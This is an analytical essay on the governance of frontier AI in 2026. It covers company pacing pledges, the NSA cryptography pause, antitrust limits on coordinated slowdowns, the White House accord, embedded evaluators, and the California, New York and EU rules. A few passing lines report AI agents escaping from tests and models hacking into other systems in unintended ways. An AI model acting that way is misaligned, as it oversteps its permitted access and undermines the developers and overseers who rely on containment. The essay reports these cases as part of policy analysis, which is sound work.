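Amodei accepts that argument only up to a point. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, he writes, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that some experts put that lead at about 90 days. On this reasoning, competition with China is a reason to refuse a two-year pause but a poor reason to refuse a six-week delay. Once companies have used up the lead, however, they would have to rebuild it before they could delay again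 without falling behind.

### Steps that companies took alone

On 12 September, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development themselves, without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know this was another bid for regulatory capture. It was a fair test, though his motives may have been political.

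Altman partly accepted the challenge. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. A precedent should work this way, with one company acting first and its main rival promising almost at once to follow. But in October the three dismissed researchers were still asking OpenAI to honour that promise.

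Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing a listing costs more than posting on social media, though a company may have several reasons to postpone.

Anthropic gave its clearest answer on 30 November, when Amodei published a sequel to his essay. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he disclosed that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Six weeks is about half of a 90-day lead, so Anthropic made a modest but real sacrifice before any law required it. The delay also weakens Gao's claim that nobody will slow down unilaterally, at least for short delays.

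In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei again stresses that the risks depend on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. His new proposals were more specific than September's and included a 60-to-90-day pause before a company can use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits the same day, and Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact. VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after the first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

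Sacks rejected Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments while small ones can't. That objection deserves an answer where the companies ask for rules that bind everybody, but it doesn't apply to a delay that Anthropic imposes on itself, because that only helps its competitors.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026, the government and AI companies partly reversed their usual positions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, reportedly wanted the companies to stop something, and they defended continuing it.

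Anthropic and OpenAI had each discovered, during tests of models they had not yet released, that some of the codes that keep internet traffic secure have flaws. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that they had promptly told the US government and that the public faced no immediate threat. One report would have been enough to warn officials, but each company made its own instead of leaving it to the other.

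Accounts of what happened next differ. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Wheatley relays reports that Anthropic stopped in October, and Google and OpenAI in November. But he also dates the order to the week before the NSA's public warning in early December, so either the companies stopped before a formal order or one of the dates is wrong. The joint statement mentions restricted access to the findings and new safeguards, but no pause.

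On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

If the reported dates are right, Anthropic stopped a valuable line of research about a month before its main rivals did. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated and worried that Chinese labs would catch up. Stopping early would be a striking exception to the rule that nobody stops first, though Anthropic would have been obeying a powerful agency and giving up little it could sell.

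The dispute over whether a pause makes sense centers on how many people would have to join it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for continuing to stress-test codes. The companies cite Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, put it more bluntly: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

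That argument is strong if the aim is to keep a flaw from ever being discovered, but weaker if the aim is to prevent theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the labs' work, and a lab that stops producing such results leaves spies less to steal, even if every other lab continues. A pause can also give people time to replace vulnerable encryption, but probably not enough. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were hurrying, did not expect to finish moving their own systems to newer standards until the first half of 2027.

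VandeHei thinks the government handled the matter in a smart and proactive way. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He says it isn't entirely clear why officials keep this regulation hidden. Secrecy is understandable while attackers can still exploit a flaw. But neither the agency nor the companies have said whether it asked them to stop the research or whether they did, so a bank that later loses money to an undiscovered weakness could not tell who had halted the work that might have found it.

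## Whether competing companies may lawfully agree to slow down

If the NSA did ask Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to stop their cryptography research, each company could accept without consulting the others. If the three had instead agreed with each other to stop, a court might have treated their agreement as a cartel. Amodei therefore wants the government's help before rivals discuss a common pace. In his September essay he asked it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

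### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so courts interpret the law as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means a court will condemn them without asking why they were made or whether they raised prices. Two bakers who agree to charge the same price, or to bake 100 fewer loaves each, have made this kind of agreement. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their harms to competition against their benefits to it. Two bakers who split the cost of testing flour for mould would probably win under that rule.

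Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. An AI company that decides on its own to delay a model therefore doesn't violate it, however long the delay lasts and even if a rival's delay prompted the decision.

Losing a case is expensive because private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. Suppose a court found that an illegal slowdown had made subscriptions worth $1 a month less to 10 million people for six months. The subscribers would have lost $60 million, and the companies would owe them $180 million. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) adds that state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials choose not to. He thinks the prospect of years in court deters companies from cooperating even when they would probably win.

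### From shared findings to a shared speed limit

Sharing safety findings carries the least legal risk. If Anthropic learns how its agents escaped from a test and tells OpenAI, neither company sells less as a result. But the same conversation may turn to launch dates, prices or the size of the next model. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, notes that the Justice Department treats an exchange of information as a possible violation even if nobody fixes a price.

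Common safety tests also carry little antitrust risk. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, says joint safety testing ordinarily helps competition, partly because customers can then trust and compare products. Abbott is a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only those of each other's models that were already on sale. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators.

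Common release standards are legally riskier. A rule that nobody releases a model until it passes certain tests will delay some products and may shut out a small company that can't afford the tests. Singh sees a similar danger in Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Claude Mythos model to find and fix security flaws, so Google could repair its browser before smaller rivals had the same chance. Even though the project had a real safety purpose, a court might call this a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se.

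An agreement to limit training or the rate of progress is the riskiest legally, because it looks most like an ordinary agreement between competitors to restrict output. Frontier companies compete largely by releasing better models, and they would be agreeing to release fewer. Even if their existing models stayed on sale and customers could use AI as much as before, an agreement not to improve the product could still harm customers. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls under cover of joint research, and the carmakers settled.

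The legal risk also depends on how companies arrange a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers are told of the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. A signed agreement to pause could be illegal per se. A version in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

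The features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove there was an agreement. Similarly, a company that makes a conditional offer to delay a model is fairly safe while its rivals ignore the offer, but once they accept, they may all have joined an illegal agreement.

OpenAI's charter makes the unusual promise that if a careful rival comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but it can't assist a rival without the rival's consent, so keeping the promise could create an agreement to cut output. Felstead doubts this will ever matter, because the charter doesn't define which rivals would qualify.

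### Safety as a defence

A safety purpose is a weaker defence than most people expect. In the leading case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers who had banned competitive bidding argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges may consider whether an agreement helps competition, but they can't approve it on the grounds that competition is dangerous.

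AI companies that agreed to slow down would make much the same argument as the engineers. The models of AI races suggest that competition itself pushes developers to take risks. Even if that is true, the argument may fail in court.

Felstead thinks a judge might treat AI differently, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't the companies' customers. This helps the companies only a little, since a badly designed bridge also endangers drivers who didn't hire its engineer.

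The companies would do better to argue that their agreement makes the product more useful to customers. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason to college football because a league can't exist without some common rules. The Court still struck down the limits on televised games. This reasoning could support a shared safety test that lets hospitals compare models. It offers much weaker support for an agreement to slow development, since companies can clearly sell AI without one.

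### Ways to make an agreement lawful

The quickest remedy may be for the Justice Department and the FTC to explain what they will allow. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. The agencies were still working on the new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In them, the agencies could commit to judging some pauses under the rule of reason. But even Abbott, who wants generous protection for safety work, would not extend it to naked agreements on output, meaning those that serve no wider joint project.

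Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department expects to challenge the plan. A favourable letter doesn't rule out a later case, but it makes one much less likely. Singh points out that the department expedited such letters during the COVID-19 pandemic for medical suppliers working together. Those suppliers wanted to deliver more masks and medicines, though, while AI companies would be asking to deliver less.

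The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects joint research. It guarantees the rule of reason and can limit plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses, which would be $60 million in the earlier example. But it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary restrictions tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability in a model.

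Congress could go further and create an exemption. Two months before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed one as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 13 July 2026). It would let companies exchange information to coordinate a delay in training or releasing AI, if they first told the attorney general in writing which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and had no other substantial purpose.

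Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. It had not become law when Amodei asked for his waiver. Under the July text, companies had to notify the attorney general but didn't need approval, and a separate clause exempted their notices from disclosure, so the public might not have learned what they had agreed to. The text's explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets covered only the sharing of safety information, not coordinated delays.

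A government rule requiring every developer to stop at a given danger level would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

| Remedy | Could it cover a limit on progress? | Would it protect companies from private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Perhaps | No |
| Business review letter | Perhaps, for one plan | No |
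| Research act as it stands | No | It can reduce damages for joint research |
| Schiff and Banks's amendment | Yes, with notice | It gives a defence that companies must prove |
| Binding government rule | Yes, without an agreement | Largely |

Amodei's word "waiver" could mean either a promise by federal agencies not to sue or an exemption passed by Congress. Full protection would require the exemption, because the agencies can't stop customers from suing.

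### Objections to a waiver

Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, object that an antitrust waiver would let the leading companies write rules that protect them. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, similarly said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and antitrust exemptions at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was speaking for himself, but by October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption.

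Like Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, this objection applies to rules that bind outsiders, not to limits that the leading companies place only on themselves. Suppose five leading companies agree on tests costing $50 million and persuade cloud companies to rent chips only to developers that pass them. A start-up with $20 million couldn't afford the tests, so it couldn't compete, however safe its model was.

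Even if the leading companies restricted only themselves, they could gain at their customers' expense. In the two-company model of the race, the gain from slowing down together comes entirely from avoiding disaster. Real companies would also save money by buying fewer chips and training fewer models while charging the same prices. An outsider couldn't tell from their profits whether they had made a safety agreement or formed an ordinary cartel. A waiver for sharing accident reports therefore needs much less supervision than one for agreeing on the pace of development.

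In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of antitrust specialists how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, thought agencies should not weigh safety against competition. At least one would accept an exemption. The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers without names, so the answers are useful as arguments but a poor measure of opinion in the profession.

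### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, mostly on the day the essay came out, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed it. They trace the alleged coordination back to the employees' statement in July, and argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

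The public evidence of an agreement looks weak. The endorsements were vague, and courts usually require more than similar statements or behaviour to infer a conspiracy. The July statement asked the US government for help, and antitrust law generally protects people who petition the government together. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something, which may be hard because OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the autumn. Private messages in which the companies agreed on a common timetable would make the plaintiffs' case much stronger.

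No court appears to have ruled on the claims as of early December. The suit can still discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers now have an actual complaint to show an executive who wants to contact a rival.

The plaintiffs object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or even for an exemption. This distinction is also the best argument for calling antitrust an excuse. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

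### How much of the delay antitrust explains

Antitrust law explains little of AI companies' delay in taking precautions so far. OpenAI paused some work in August, and Anthropic later delayed training its next model by six weeks, both without an antitrust waiver. Companies can also admit embedded evaluators, publish accident reports and improve their monitoring without any agreement between them. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

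The law better explains why companies have no binding agreement on pace, since cautious lawyers would have good reason to advise against one. But even for a binding agreement, other obstacles came first. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI companies to pause their training runs for six months. None did, and Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Inspections could solve that problem, but antitrust would then become a serious barrier, because a pause that companies can verify and enforce is also the easiest to attack in court.

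A company that thinks the law is the main obstacle could draft a plan with its rivals' lawyers and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The plan would have to state how much the company wants everyone to slow down.

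## What company pledges and existing laws require

A company doesn't need an antitrust exemption to keep its own promises or obey the law. How much a promise or a law protects anyone depends on five questions:

1. Is the duty specific enough that a company could clearly fail it?
2. Who checks?
3. Who sees the result?
4. What follows a breach?
5. Can the company change the duty alone?

A developer that promises to "test its models thoroughly" can hardly break that promise, because it decides what counts as thorough. If it had to show an outside laboratory that a new model refuses 99% of requests for help with nerve gas, and publish the score, anyone could see a failure. Even then, the failure might not matter if the developer could sell the model anyway, or lower the threshold to 90% the week before the launch.

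### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed a short set of safety promises at the White House. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026).

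Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
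3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The ban on unintended hacking is the most specific part, since a company can clearly fail it, and several signatories had done so that summer. The rest is vague. The text is under 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and it sets no level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. Some signatories were already doing some of what they pledged (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

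Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, which reports to the company's board. Directors usually count as independent if they have no job or significant business with the company, but at Meta and SpaceX, one man at each company can replace them. Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft of the accord. Two weeks before the signing, Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against a standards body for the whole industry. The accord suits him because it sends every audit to the company's own board, although it could still be useful at a company with stronger directors.

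The companies that signed the accord accepted a duty to take precautions, but the accord does not hold them accountable for keeping it, because it has no penalties and signatories are free to withdraw. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

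A company that breaks a pledge can still violate the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC could act, for example, against a company that advertised an independent audit and never had one. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust". Duball also notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

For two months the accord had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed deadlines with them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to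 review compliance, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These dates make the accord easier to check, because in January anyone can ask Meta or SpaceX for the name of its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start before there is a standard to audit against, because each company writes its own internal standards and these are due a month later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, but none of the published commitments requires a company to send him an audit.

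An earlier voluntary framework was even harder for outsiders to judge. The White House and the leading companies agreed on it in August, and officials annoyed smaller developers by keeping it private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

### What became of earlier pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. They promised, for example, to have outsiders help test models before release and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later.

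In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%. A low score may reflect secrecy more than neglect, especially in security, where a company has good reason to say little. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping a promise, the promise gives it little reason to make an effort.

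The next pledges were more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. A few other companies joined later. About a dozen companies eventually published frameworks. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished it in August 2025.

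That month, a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. It faced no penalty because the pledge doesn't provide for any. Several frameworks now let a company take its rivals' weaker precautions into account.

The Seoul pledge still had some effect, because it asked companies to publish a document by a fixed date and anyone could see who was late. Most of the leading developers now have a written policy that critics can judge them by. California later wrote a similar requirement into law.

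### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's pledge to admit embedded evaluators goes further than the accord in that outsiders would have continuing access and would examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products. In November, Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

He compares them to the teams of examiners that federal agencies keep at the largest American banks year-round. By law, these examiners can see any record they ask for, and a bank can't send them home. If they find a problem, they can demand that the bank fix it, and their agency can fine the bank, restrict its business or remove its managers. Banks help pay for this through fees to the agencies, so no bank sets its own examiner's salary. Some senior examiners have to wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised.

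Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the comparison fails because embedded evaluators would have none of this legal backing. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn will eventually apply to work for the company, and that evaluators who earn as much will probably be paid by people invested in it. He likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to expose. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who thinks that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that it has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it.

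The objection about pay is serious but has practical answers. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits. An industry-wide levy could fund better salaries, and evaluators' contracts could include a waiting period like the bank examiners'. No contract can fully resolve the objection about authority, because a company that can end an evaluator's access can do so just when the findings become embarrassing.

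Legal authority doesn't guarantee results either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but not acted forcefully enough.

Unlike a bank examiner, whose findings are confidential by law, an embedded evaluator who is free to publish could warn customers, legislators and rival companies, even without the power to fine anyone. The most important term in an evaluator's contract is therefore the one that sets who decides what becomes public. If the company can delete whatever it calls a trade secret, outsiders will learn little more than the company would have told them itself.

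### The planned standards authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also plan a shared body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. Shared standards could fix a weakness in the accord, under which each auditor works to a standard written by the company it audits.

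The idea comes from Hassabis, who in July proposed an American body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). He expected the industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need expert staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

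His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the business. It has this power because the law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals.

The AI body would start without either of these supports. The companies are going ahead "without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Nobody has yet said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules, and a developer that disliked the rules could stay out. Antitrust law would also limit how members could punish outsiders.

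Stan reports that the three companies originally wanted federal oversight but did not get it because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. This makes the private version look more like a second choice than an attempt to avoid regulation, but it will have the same weaknesses whatever the motive.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

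- publish a safety framework, and follow it
- publish a report, including a summary of their risk assessments, when they release a new frontier model
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days
- send the same office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally

The Act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the state attorney general can sue for its penalties.

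The Act sets detailed paperwork requirements but no minimum level of safety. Each company chooses its own danger thresholds and may change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company must then follow its framework. A bad side effect is that a company with a vague framework is harder to catch breaking it than one that makes precise promises.

In an early dispute, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the Act with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.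 The state does not appear to have fined anyone under the Act so far.

A fine would not hurt much. The maximum is $1 million per violation, about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties and far less for OpenAI or Google. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit would hurt more, especially for a company about to sell shares.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended law closely follows California's. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

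New York will still be stricter than California in two respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has some experience examining companies that know more about their own business than its examiners do.

### The European Union

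The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which is a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

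A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the law, but has to show in some other way that it does.

These duties are strongest on the two tests that the pledges fail most badly. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and make a company restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the maximum is €1.5 billion, about eleven days' revenue.

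The duties also have weaknesses. Companies still set many of their own risk limits, and most of what they tell the AI Office stays confidential. The EU law applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, but several of 2026's worst incidents happened during testing. California's rule on internal use fits those cases better, though its penalties are much smaller. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer under the EU rules yet, which is unsurprising after four months.

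### Pledges and laws compared

| Duty | Specific? | Who checks | Who sees the result | After a breach | Can the company change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Mostly vague, now with some dates | An auditor the company hires | The company's board | Nothing set | Yes |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Fairly | Outsiders the company admits | Depends on the contract | Bad publicity | Yes |
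| Planned standards authority | Not yet | Auditors it certifies | Not settled | Not settled | It could refuse to join |
| California | On paperwork, not on safety levels | Attorney general | Public, partly the state only | Up to $1 million per violation | Its own framework, with published reasons |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much like California | A new state office, attorney general | Public, partly the state only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Its own framework |
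| European Union | Fairly | The AI Office | Mostly the AI Office | Up to 3% of revenue, or withdrawal of the model | No, though it sets many risk limits |

### The fight over federal law

Congress has passed no comparable law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refused. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses a federal blueprint that OpenAI published that same week. OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into national law.

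Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI policy obsolete. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Anthropic has changed its position on regulation more than once. In 2025 the company supported laws that only required disclosure. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for binding rules like those for aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The testers would be either a public agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The government could block a model that failed.

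Anthropic privately circulated a draft AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The draft would have required no licence for evaluators, and would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

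There is a reasonable case for involving a court after the unpublished June order against Anthropic, and Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism in an essay that month. But "imminent" is a very demanding standard for a model nobody has used yet, and dropping the licences removed the government's control over who does the testing. Requiring a court to approve a ban within a few days would guard against favouritism without such a demanding standard.

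In November, Amodei named five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing. These are considerably stronger than the leaked draft. But a revised draft will be better evidence of what Anthropic will accept, because legislators can vote only on a bill's text.

The leaked draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Others have tried to override state laws more directly. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

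Companies have a fair argument for a single national rule. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and 50 different reporting forms would waste money without making anyone safer. But a federal law that overrides the states and requires less than they do would leave Americans with fewer protections than they have now. Congress could avoid this by setting a national minimum and letting states go further, though this would mean some duplicated paperwork.

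### Lobbying and campaign money

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. More money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports one national standard and opposes strict state rules, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest donors included Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The fund's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

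In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In June, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals on model testing and job losses.

This spending weakens the claim that companies are simply waiting for the government to set the rules, because they and their leaders are paying heavily to influence what it decides. It doesn't prove that anyone bought a vote. Brockman signed an accord that says it may one day "make sense to codify these steps", but he also funds a campaign against some of the people who have already codified similar steps. His positions are consistent if he objects only to state laws, though there is still no federal law for him to support.

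### The case for and against self-regulation

Companies know their systems far better than any official and can act on that knowledge immediately. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September without waiting for a regulator. The RAISE Act will take effect more than 18 months after the legislature first passed it, while frontier companies release new models every few months. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room to innovate, including in safety.

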